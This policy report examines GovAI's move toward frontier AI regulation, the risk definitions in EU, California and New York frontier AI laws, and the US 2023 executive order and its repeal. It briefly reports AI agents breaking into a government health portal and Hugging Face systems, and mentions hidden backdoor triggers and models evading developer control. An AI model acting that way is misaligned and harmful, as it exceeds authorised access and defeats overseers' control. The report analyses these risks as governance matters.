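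## How GovAI moved from structural risk to frontier regulation

GovAI took part in both the early work on structural risk and the 2023 case for regulating frontier models. Its founder, Dafoe, co-wrote the 2019 article, and *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, four of them with GovAI affiliations. GovAI's records can therefore be used to check whether work on frontier models at one influential institution replaced work on structural risk or was added to it.

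### The agenda of 2018

In 2018 Dafoe divided AI governance research into three areas. The technical landscape covered how fast AI was improving, what it might make possible and how hard it would be to make safe. AI politics covered how companies, governments, researchers and the public compete and bargain over AI. Its topics ranged from job losses and surveillance to races between countries. Ideal governance covered the values and institutions people would want for a world with advanced AI.

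The agenda deliberately set no priorities. Dafoe thought the field had a vast range of work to do and that researchers should specialise according to their skills and interests. But he put great weight on institutions. He considered the right ones plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with the catastrophic risks he listed, and wrote that without them perhaps "nothing short of a technical miracle" would be enough.

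One scenario in the agenda anticipated later frontier policy. In it, a leading laboratory realises that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in areas such as persuasion or cyber-operations within 6 to 24 months, but nobody knows which abilities will come first or how to build them safely. Dafoe used it to explain why the field was urgent. Frontier regulation developed a concern that GovAI had from the start, though it was one of many in 2018.

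Dafoe's work stayed broad over the next two years. It included the 2019 article, a 2020 essay that favoured a varied portfolio of research, and a 2020 paper on cooperative AI, the study of AI systems that can cooperate with people and one another or help people cooperate with each other.

### Independence and a new director

GovAI grew out of research groups that started at Yale in 2016 and Oxford in 2017. It became independent of Oxford in June 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Ben Garfinkel, who had been with the organisation for five years, became acting director, and Dafoe became president.

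In GovAI's review of that year, Garfinkel wrote that leaving the university had given GovAI more freedom in hiring and fundraising, and that it might now help connect research with policy. He gave no sign of wanting to concentrate on frontier models. He singled out the paper on cooperative AI, which had led to a $15 million foundation. His research was on the causes of war and AI's implications for security, so the change of director does not by itself explain GovAI's later move to frontier regulation.

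Dafoe left to join DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been informally advising its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and its co-founder Shane Legg, and thought he could be more useful inside the company, where he would understand the decisions they faced. He also said that at pivotal moments in history, much depends on a few individuals and the ideas available to them. That is an unusual argument from someone known for emphasising structure, but the two views are compatible if such moments are rare. He now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, where his team tests models for dangerous capabilities, advises on regulation and tries to anticipate the effects of more powerful AI. He left GovAI's board in 2024.

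### Dafoe's later views

Dafoe changed jobs, but his beliefs seem to have changed much less. In the interview he used Japan to illustrate how competition limits a society's choices. In his account, Japan's rulers were able to give up firearms for roughly two centuries, until American steamships arrived in 1853 and showed that Japan could no longer defend its way of life. Japan then industrialised within a few decades.

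Dafoe applied similar reasoning to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. If researchers solved the problem completely but the great powers remained hostile, each would have obedient AI systems working against the others, and they could still fight a devastating war. If researchers solved only 90% of the problem but countries coordinated well, they could restrict AI to the uses for which it was safe. He concluded that alignment is not sufficient for a good outcome and may not even be necessary.

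He also discussed the hope that advanced AI will be so good at cooperation that it will solve structural problems for us, which could justify leaving them alone. He gave several reasons for doubt. AI systems may have stranger goals than people do and may find it harder to understand one another. Someone could also plant a hidden trigger that reverses a system's behaviour, which would make its past conduct a poor guide to whether others should trust it.

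### A count of publications

GovAI's annual reports list its publications, which makes it possible to count them by subject. The table below sorts them by title, and by summary where the reports give one, under this rule:

- **Structural or societal:** mainly about how AI or another new technology affects the economy, politics or relations between states, how AI agents deal with one another and with people and institutions, or how society can adapt.
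- **Frontier:** mainly about the dangers of highly capable general-purpose models, the safety practices of their developers, or regulation of either, including through control of compute.
- **Other:** everything else, such as opinion surveys, general AI law, international institutions and studies of the hardware industry.

| Period | Structural or societal | Frontier | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
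| 2021 | 9 (38%) | 0 | 15 (62%) | 24 |
| January 2023 to March 2024 | 7 (19%) | 20 (54%) | 10 (27%) | 37 |
| 2024, titles not listed before | 3 (13%) | 11 (48%) | 9 (39%) | 23 |
| 2025 | 8 (29%) | 14 (50%) | 6 (21%) | 28 |

The figures come from Garfinkel's review, GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They exclude blog posts, opinion articles and policy advice. They also leave out 2022, so they cannot be used to tell whether the change began before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

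The growth of frontier work is too large to be an artefact of the coding. In 2024, GovAI itself named compute governance, frontier risk management and frontier regulation as its core research areas, and described the economics of AI and the governance of AI agents as "emerging" ones. The trend in structural work is less certain. Structural work fell sharply as a share, but the numbers are small and a few coding decisions could change them.

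For instance, Garfinkel's review lists seven papers under political science and international relations. The table includes three of them as structural, because the others are about diplomacy or rule-making rather than the effects of a technology. Counting all seven would raise the number of structural papers in 2021 from nine to 13. A stricter reader might leave out five of the eight structural papers in 2025, because they are about AI agents.

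Some papers belong in two groups. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) examines policies that let a company weaken its safeguards because a rival has released a risky model. This is a textbook collective action problem, but the paper counts as frontier work because it analyses developers' safety policies. The count also gives a short single-author paper the same weight as an international report with dozens of authors.

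The structural work also depended heavily on a few people. The economist Anton Korinek wrote or co-wrote four of the nine structural papers in 2021 and four of the seven in the next period. Every structural paper in 2025 had Alan Chan, who works on AI agents, or Sam Manning, who works on labour markets, as an author. One person joining or leaving could therefore change the totals substantially.

GovAI's work on military and great-power politics declined most clearly. None of its new titles in 2024 or 2025 is mainly about war or the balance of power between states, although both were central to the 2018 agenda. GovAI's spending rose from $3.9 million in 2023 to $11.9 million in 2025, while its output on structural risk stayed about the same.

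### The citation of the 2019 article

When Anderljung and colleagues attribute large-scale harm to misuse or accident in *Frontier AI Regulation*, they cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe's earlier article (reference 26) and the May 2023 paper on model evaluation by Shevlane and colleagues.

Citing the 2019 article for the two terms is reasonable, because it does explain them. But a reader who did not look it up would not know that it also criticises relying on them alone.

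Ignorance of structural risk is unlikely to explain the shift. Dafoe was the senior author of the May paper, which openly set structural risks aside, and Anderljung and colleagues thank him for feedback on the July paper. Jess Whittlestone, one of the July paper's six lead contributors, had co-written *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. Another author, Shahar Avin, had worked on the 2020 report on epistemic security. Elizabeth Seger, that report's lead author, also led GovAI's 2023 study of the risks and benefits of releasing powerful models openly.

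These researchers knew about structural risk and chose to write about something else. That fits the division-of-labour reading, but it also fits the displacement reading, because working on frontier models in 2023 left them less time for other topics.

### Possible reasons for the shift

Sudden demand from governments best explains the timing of GovAI's shift. GovAI said that policymakers had "quite abruptly" woken up to the possibility that AI could transform society, and that 2023 was the moment it had spent years preparing for. It wrote memos for British officials, lent staff to the government's technology department and spoke at the first global AI Safety Summit. *Frontier AI Regulation* soon appeared in expert testimony to both houses of the US Congress.

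Government demand does not fully explain why GovAI chose frontier models, because governments were also asking about other subjects. Korinek, for example, submitted evidence on AI and the workforce to a US Senate forum in 2023, and the summit's agenda ranged from misinformation to loss of control over AI.

Tractability may account for the rest of the shift. GovAI noted that governments felt pressure to act but had few concrete proposals to choose from. Frontier regulation gave them a small number of companies to regulate and a measurable input, compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which several GovAI researchers co-wrote, points out that governments can also withhold compute because its supply chain is very concentrated. Dafoe's advice to put effort where the system will not push back with equal force also fits this explanation. But it is an inference,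 since GovAI did not give tractability as its reason for changing course.

The evidence about funders is weaker. According to the EA Forum, by July 2022 GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2024 GovAI expected a new Open Philanthropy grant to cover most of its costs for two years. An organisation so dependent on one donor has good reason to pay attention to that donor's interests. However, Open Philanthropy was already funding GovAI in 2021, when GovAI published no frontier papers by this count. Attributing the shift to the funder would require evidence that its priorities changed or that it attached conditions to its grants, and GovAI's reports contain no evidence of either.

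The movement of staff to AI companies is a more plausible influence, at least on the 2023 paper. Seven of its 24 authors, including three of the six lead contributors, worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. One of those three, Jade Leung of OpenAI, had worked closely with Dafoe at GovAI. People at these companies know a lot about models and their safety tests, and it would be natural for their proposals to reflect that.

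The departures GovAI reported in 2023 and early 2024 are weaker evidence about its research. The two people who went to Anthropic had worked on partnerships and research management. Lennart Heim, its best-known researcher on compute, left for RAND, which is not an AI company. It is also hard to tell cause from effect, since people who already wanted to work on frontier models had the strongest reason to join the companies building them.

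GovAI's own decisions give some support to the idea of a deliberate division of labour. In 2023 it hired Manning as its first staff researcher on labour automation, saying that it wanted a wider range of expertise and expected the subject to become more important. Its researchers also studied the limits of frontier regulation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) starts from the problem that capable models spread to more developers, and proposes ways for society to avoid, defend against and repair harm.

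That evidence is good for economics and later for AI agents. It is much weaker for relations between states, because GovAI's reports do not identify anyone it was leaving that subject to. Nuclear specialists had already covered part of that subject, but their work does not show that GovAI planned around them.

Therefore, government demand and tractability together best explain the shift. Neither implies that GovAI had decided structural risk was unimportant, and Dafoe's interview suggests that GovAI's founder, at least, had not.

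### Wider work in 2025 and plans for 2026

GovAI said its 2025 research covered a wider range of topics than in earlier years. One study of US companies estimated that language models could directly affect an average of 17% of their workers' tasks, or 47% if the companies partly built the models into workplace software. A randomised trial of newer AI tools in legal work found productivity gains of 34% to 140% on most of the tasks tested. These studies measure how AI could affect work, which is the first step in an argument about structural effects, but not how employers, workers and governments will respond.

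*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) comes closer to the structural perspective, since it proposes changing the setting in which agents operate rather than the models themselves. It argues that making an agent well-behaved is not enough, because those who deal with it need assurance that a human will be accountable if its user orders something illegal. The paper calls for shared systems outside the agents, comparable to the protocols that secure online payments. These systems would link actions to particular agents and users, shape how agents interact, and help detect and repair harm.

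GovAI kept working on frontier models as its scope broadened. Its research staff grew from 11 to 17 during the year, and it set up two teams, which work on risk management at AI companies and on threats such as AI-assisted bioterrorism. On its website, GovAI still describes its central focus as the threats that general-purpose AI may pose to security, and says it also supports work on a wider set of risks, including unemployment and inequality.

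For 2026, GovAI planned to invest further in risk management, threat modelling, US policy and the economics of AI. It also hoped to expand into society's resilience to AI, the effects of automating AI research, and governments' use of AI, including military use. Dafoe's agenda had covered this last subject at length, but it had since almost disappeared from GovAI's publication lists.

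## What frontier AI laws count as a risk

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that put duties on developers of frontier models, and each law defines the harm that developers must look for. The EU's definition is broad enough to include some structural risks, but its code of practice names only four dangers that developers must always assess. California and New York share a much narrower definition, which leaves out nearly all structural risk.

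### The EU's definition of systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk by three conditions:

- The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
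- It can spread at scale along the value chain, the series of businesses that build on a model and sell the results.

The second condition could cover many structural risks, since mass unemployment or a collapse of public trust would clearly harm society as a whole. The first condition is harder to meet, especially for risks that grow as AI use spreads rather than appearing first in the newest models. If companies start replacing accountants with AI and only the newest models can do the work, the risk is arguably specific to those models' capabilities. Once cheap older models can do it too, a developer could argue that the risk no longer qualifies, even though far more accountants would be losing their jobs.

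The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* covers more than weapons and accidents. A recital is an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties of its own. This one's examples of systemic risk include disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of false content. It links systemic risk to a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

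The resulting duties fall on the model's provider, usually the company that developed it. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed under the Act to have high-impact capabilities. According to Hannes Snellman's *General-purpose AI models*, the European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. These duties do not apply to companies that only use the model, or to competing developers as a group.

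The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left the definition and these duties unchanged.

### The code of practice

Providers can show that they meet their duties by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* notes that a provider who follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show that it complies in some other adequate way. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models with systemic risk, not to "AI systems", the products companies build with them.

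CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that providers must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- loss of control over the model;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- harmful manipulation.

The first and third mostly concern misuse, and the second mostly concerns accidents. Harmful manipulation comes closest to a structural concern because it overlaps with epistemic security.

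The code still covers other societal risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that providers must also list possible risks from five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights and to society. Examples include threats to critical sectors and democratic processes. A provider that identifies one of these as a systemic risk must write scenarios for how it could happen, estimate its likelihood and severity, and keep adding safeguards until the risk is acceptable.

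The code puts four risks on every provider's list, and each provider makes the first judgement about any others. A company has little reason to add mass unemployment if it must then analyse and reduce that risk. The Commission could object that the list is incomplete, but it would have to show that the missing risk met all three conditions in the Act.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

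The duties on models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the article on fines took effect a year later, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Under the Act, whose full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

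The 2026 amendments also made the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The office can therefore examine both a model and the chatbot its developer sells. This extends supervision somewhat beyond the model but adds no new kind of harm to the definition of systemic risk.

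### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. In the text of AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

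- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law's opening findings attribute catastrophic risks to "malicious uses and malfunctions", which correspond closely to misuse and accidents.

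The phrase "single incident" excludes the most harms. Suppose a model acting alone stole $1,000 from each of two million people over a year. The total loss would be $2 billion, but if a court treated each theft as a separate incident, none would come near the threshold. Most structural harms build up from many small events like these. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

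SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It counts later training as well as the main run, so it would cover the earlier example of a model that passes 10²⁶ only with later training included. Any developer of such a model must publish basic information about it on release. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

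The heavier duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. Brookings, an American think tank, estimates that there are about five to eight of them. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

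New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same compute and revenue triggers as SB 53. It gives developers only 72 hours to report most incidents, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners.

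Congress could override both laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law where the two conflict. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed suspending state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would also override state AI laws, but in exchange it would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Both proposals are drafts, so neither changes what developers must do now.

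### Four harms under the three laws

The table shows how the laws apply to four harms that could occur even if every model worked as its developer intended. The EU column covers only the Act's rules for models with systemic risk.

| Harm | EU model rules | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A price-cutting race shortens safety testing | Indirect duty: each provider must still assess and reduce its model's risks, before and after release | Indirect duty: each large developer must follow its published framework, and explain any material change within 30 days | Same as SB 53, from January 2027 |
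| AI displaces workers on a mass scale | No specific duty; applies to a provider only if the risk qualifies as systemic | None | None |
| People lose trust in information | Partial duty: each provider must assess harmful manipulation, before and after release | None | None |
| One company gains dominant political influence | Partial duty: a provider must assess the part that comes from its model's ability to manipulate people or disrupt elections | None | No duty about influence; large developers must disclose their main owners before operating in the state |

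Of the structural risks, frontier AI laws do the most about the race between developers. Suppose a developer cuts its safety testing from six weeks to three to lower its prices. In the EU, it must still show that the model's risks are acceptable, and the Commission can intervene if three weeks of testing was not enough. In California, the outcome depends on the developer's own safety framework. If it committed to six weeks there, it breaks the law by stopping after three. But it can rewrite the framework, publish the new version and justify the change. SB 53 sets no minimum amount of testing and no standard for a good justification.

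A fine deters a company only if it exceeds the profit from skipping tests. A developer that expects to earn an extra $20 million by releasing a model early would still profit after paying California $1 million, unless bad publicity wiped out the rest of the gain. The EU's larger fines and common duties therefore address the race between developers better, although regulators also enforce them against one provider at a time.

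Mass job losses fall outside the state laws because they involve neither a single incident nor any of the three listed kinds of conduct. They might meet the EU's definition, but the duty would then fall on the model's developer, even though thousands of employers would be deciding whom to replace. The developer could probably do little about this except make the model less useful.

The EU's requirement relates to trust in information because it covers a model's ability to manipulate people. It would help little in the earlier newsroom example, because the fakes could come from many models that had each passed their tests.

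An AI company can gain political influence in several ways. The EU's rules on manipulation could apply if the company designed its chatbot to favour friendly politicians, but not if it spent its profits on lobbying or if ministers deferred to it because their departments could not work without its software. New York requires developers to disclose who owns them, which could help journalists and regulators but does not limit the developers' influence.

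### Laws on uses, employers and markets

The rules for frontier models are only one part of the law on AI. The EU's *AI Act* also sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, managing workers, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. These requirements depend on how people use a system, not on how much compute went into its model. The Act bans nine practices, including harmful manipulation and social scoring, and requires the makers of systems that generate synthetic content to mark that content as artificial. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections.

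The rules for models apply sooner, however. The 2026 amendments postponed the requirements for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. The EU said that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Act for overregulating high-risk systems and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly buy time. In December 2026 the Commission can therefore fine the developer of a frontier model, while the high-risk requirements for hiring software are still a year away. This makes EU law more focused on models in practice than on paper, but the official reasons for the delay do not suggest that legislators had lost interest in other harms.

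Labour and competition law also continue to apply, as the recitals in the Council of the European Union's text of the Act confirm. EU employers must consult workers' representatives before large-scale redundancies, and large American employers must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. These duties apply whether or not AI is the reason for the job cuts. They give workers time to prepare, but they deal with one employer at a time and would do little about a fall in demand for human work across the economy.

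Competition law could stop a dominant AI company from abusing its position. It generally does not prohibit a company from becoming dominant by offering a better product, and it mostly leaves political influence to lobbying and campaign finance laws. It could also make the race between developers harder to stop, because regulators usually welcome price cuts, and rivals that agreed to delay their models for more testing might have to defend the agreement as lawful.

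Laws on frontier models are the exception among AI laws in the United States. The law firm Fisher Phillips says that most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception. ZwillGen (2025), another law firm, points to state bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. This is good evidence for the division-of-labour reading when the harm is discrimination or deception, but weaker evidence when it is racing or mass unemployment, because the other laws mostly regulate how individual companies behave and not the pressure on all of them.

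### The case for narrow definitions

A law with a narrow definition of risk is easier to enforce. A court can establish whether more than 50 people died in an incident and whether a model helped to cause it. It would struggle to decide how much one model contributed to a decline in public trust over ten years, or what its developer should have done differently. Companies also need to know in advance what the law requires of them, especially if they can be fined. SB 53 applies the same reasoning to the criteria for which developers it covers. When California's Department of Technology recommends updates to these criteria, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the criteria are simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

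A narrow law also limits how many companies have to comply. In an analysis of the bill, the California Legislature recorded supporters' argument that the bill "only focuses on well-resourced AI companies" at the frontier. A law that covered every effect of AI on society would be hard to confine to eight companies and would give officials wide discretion over products they disliked.

These are strong reasons for a narrow definition in a law that punishes companies, but they do not show that other laws will deal with the remaining harms. The legislators who passed SB 53 expected to revisit it, and wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day need further legislation. The department's annual review covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of catastrophic risk.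 The review could therefore extend the law to more companies without adding new kinds of harm.

The case for narrowness is also weaker for duties to provide information. A government could require large developers to report which occupations use their models and for what tasks, without making them responsible for unemployment. The rule would be easy to enforce because officials would only have to check that the figures were complete and accurate. New York's new oversight office can already consider additional reporting requirements, but only to promote safety and transparency in line with the RAISE Act's purpose, so it probably could not ask for data on jobs.

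## The 2023 US executive order's societal provisions and their repeal

From October 2023 to January 2025, US federal policy covered many more of AI's effects than the laws on frontier models do. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report to the government. It also told agencies to deal with AI's effects on competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy and the government's own decisions. In the opening section, Biden warned that irresponsible use of AI could "displace and disempower workers", stifle competition and threaten national security.

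### Reports on frontier models

Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks closely match the dangerous capabilities that Anderljung and colleagues had listed for frontier models three months earlier.

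Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting requirements applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to report their training plans, security measures and red-teaming results, as well as who owned and possessed each model's parameters. Commerce also had to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models.

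These duties had legal force because Biden based them on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. They only required companies to report, so a company could disclose an alarming test result and still release the model. According to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), developers reported their test results, training plans and large computing clusters, and in September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly.

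### Instructions on society and government

The table lists some of the main tasks in the societal programme. Deadlines are counted from 30 October 2023, and the results come from the White House's summary and Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024).

| Area | Who had to do what | Deadline | Result by October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Agencies making AI policy: use their powers to promote competition | None | No antitrust action among the domestic achievements in the summary |
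| Workers | Council of Economic Advisers: report on AI's effects on the labour market | 180 days | Complete, by the White House's general count |
| Workers | Labor Department: report on support for displaced workers; best practices for employers | 180 days | Best practices published; report complete, by the same count |
| Civil rights | Housing Department: guidance on tenant screening and housing advertisements | 180 days | Guidance published |
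| Civil rights | Justice Department: report on AI in criminal justice | 365 days | Report sent to the president |
| Civil rights | Labor Department: guidance on discrimination in hiring by federal contractors | 365 days | Guidance published |
| Consumers | Health Department: programme to record clinical errors caused by AI | 365 days | Programme established |
| Privacy | Budget office: request for comments on how agencies assess privacy risks | 180 days | Request published |
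| Government use | Budget office: rules for agencies' own use of AI | 150 days | M-24-10, issued on day 150 |

The White House said that agencies had completed on schedule all of the more than 100 tasks due in the first year. Those tasks must include the two labour-market reports, although the summary mentions only the advice to employers. The count is the administration's assessment of its own work, and it measures whether agencies produced documents, not whether employers or landlords changed what they did.

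M-24-10 went further than most of the order's other results because agencies had to obey it. Brookings' *One year later, how has the White House AI executive order delivered* called this guidance from the budget office perhaps the order's most consequential product. The memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), told agencies to identify AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions affecting people's safety or rights. By 1 December 2024, they had to assess each system's likely effects, test it in realistic conditions, have officials who had not built it review the results, and monitor it in use. If they could not do this for a system, they had to stop using it.

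For a system that affected people's rights, agencies also had to check whether it worked worse for some demographic groups, consult the people it affected, and notify people when it led to a decision against them. Where practicable, they had to offer human review and a way to opt out of AI.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The memorandum did not cover national security systems, and it exempted the intelligence agencies from these safeguards.

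### Which parts were structural

The provisions on competition and labour come closest to the structural perspective of 2019. Biden told agencies to address concentrated control of key inputs, and the order lists chips, computing power, cloud storage and data as assets that dominant firms could use against their competitors. Competitors could remain dependent on those firms even if every model passed its safety tests. Job losses are also structural, because they come from the separate decisions of many competing employers.

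By contrast, if a hiring tool wrongly rejects qualified women, its maker can correct it or employers can stop using it, and most of the harm from that tool then ends. The order's provisions on hiring, tenant screening and clinical errors mostly dealt with harms like this, which come from particular systems, though not from frontier models. The societal programme therefore covered much more than structural risk.

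A few provisions fall in between. The budget office had to examine agencies' purchases of personal information from data brokers. Those purchases help make such data profitable to collect, one of the structural effects Zwetsloot and Dafoe had discussed. Young also recommended buying AI in ways that did not entrench the largest suppliers, for example by choosing products that work with several cloud providers. Since the federal government is the largest buyer in the US economy, its contracts could influence the market without a new law.

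The structural provisions were also among the weakest in the order. Biden's instructions did not bind independent regulators, so he could only encourage the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, to consider using its powers. For workers, the order produced reports and voluntary advice. It asked the Labor Department to identify options for legislation, which only Congress could pass. Of the domestic achievements in the White House's summary, a pilot scheme that had given more than 150 research teams access to computing and other AI resources probably did the most to reduce dependence on large companies.

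No part of the order directly addressed the race between developers to cut safety testing. The reporting duty might have slightly discouraged such cuts, because companies knew officials would see their test results. More competition could have made the industry less concentrated but intensified the race.

### Revocation and the reasons for it

President Donald Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that day, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. In *Executive Order 14148* (2025), he gave general reasons for the rescissions, mainly objections to diversity programmes and Biden's border policies, and did not explain why he objected to the AI order.

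Trump gave a more specific reason three days later in Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). The order's aim was "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted in the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). It required Trump's advisers to write an action plan and review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and the budget office to revise M-24-10.

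The revocation nullified Biden's order but did not address the actions agencies had already taken under it (Brookings, *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, 2025), so the review was necessary. M-24-10, for example, stayed in place until the budget office replaced it in April.

The two presidents disagreed about whether safeguards help or hinder the use of AI. Biden argued that the country could gain AI's benefits only by reducing its risks, and that Americans would trust the technology only if the law held developers and users accountable. Trump's administration regarded many of Biden's requirements as bureaucratic obstacles. This complaint has some independent support. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found that agencies and suppliers could struggle to follow the growing body of AI guidance on top of ordinary purchasing rules.

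That is a good reason to simplify the rules for government purchases, but it does not apply to the rest of the order. The reporting duty covered only companies that could afford enormous training runs, and a report would have been a minor expense for them. The same reason also does not justify ending the government's work on studying job losses or promoting competition.

The revocation ended the order's reporting duty for frontier models along with its provisions on workers and competition, and a change of president explains both losses. The episode is therefore better evidence that the societal programme was fragile than that policy on frontier models displaced it. A division of labour between frontier rules and other policies is unreliable if the other policies depend on an executive order, which the next president can revoke in a day.

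### The safeguards that survived

On 3 April 2025 the budget office replaced M-24-10 with a memorandum known as M-25-21. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, merged the two older categories into "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had 365 days to apply seven minimum practices to such systems or stop using them:

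- testing before use;
- an assessment of the system's likely effects, including on civil rights;
- continued monitoring;
- training for the staff who operate it;
- human oversight;
- human review and appeals, when appropriate;
- a way for users and the public to give feedback.

Most of these practices come from M-24-10, and Brookings found the continuity more striking than the change. But the seven practices leave out several of M-24-10's safeguards. Suppose an agency uses AI to reject a woman's claim for benefits. M-24-10 would normally have required the agency to tell her that AI had led to the rejection and, where practicable, to let her choose a human decision-maker instead. M-25-21 still provides for an appeal, but none of the seven practices requires the agency to tell her about the AI or let her opt out. If she does not know AI was involved, she may not realise she has grounds to appeal.

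The new memorandum is slightly stricter in one respect and looser in others. Brookings notes that it explicitly requires agencies to disclose their waivers, though Young had already required public summaries where the law allowed. Vought exempted limited pilot programmes from the minimum practices and gave agencies until April 2026 to comply, 16 months after the original deadline. FAS describes the result as a more flexible model that leaves more to each agency.

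A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers agencies' purchases of AI. According to Brookings, it keeps most of the earlier principles, including a competitive market and protection against dependence on one supplier. It also urges agencies to buy American AI and bars suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without an agency's consent.

The surviving safeguards mainly address harms from particular systems, such as wrongful decisions and discrimination. They were easier to keep because the budget office could itself impose them on agencies, and because an administration that wants to use more AI still needs it to work.

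### Federal policy in late 2026

The White House returned to frontier AI with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It asks each company to take four steps:

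- adopt strong internal controls;
- give a team the job of preventing its AI from breaking into other systems;
- hire an independent auditor to check the controls;
- set up a committee of its board to consider the auditors' reports.

The second step was a response to a series of such intrusions. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that OpenAI's agents had entered an Australian government health portal and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

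Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the text leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the meeting that discussions were continuing on how to address the technology's "very real risks".

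Görgen's main objection is that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company that breaks its promises. The 2023 order was stronger on reporting because it required developers to send their test results to the government. Trump also proposed a committee of about ten people to oversee the industry, but when Görgen wrote, two days after the signing, it had no defined members or powers.

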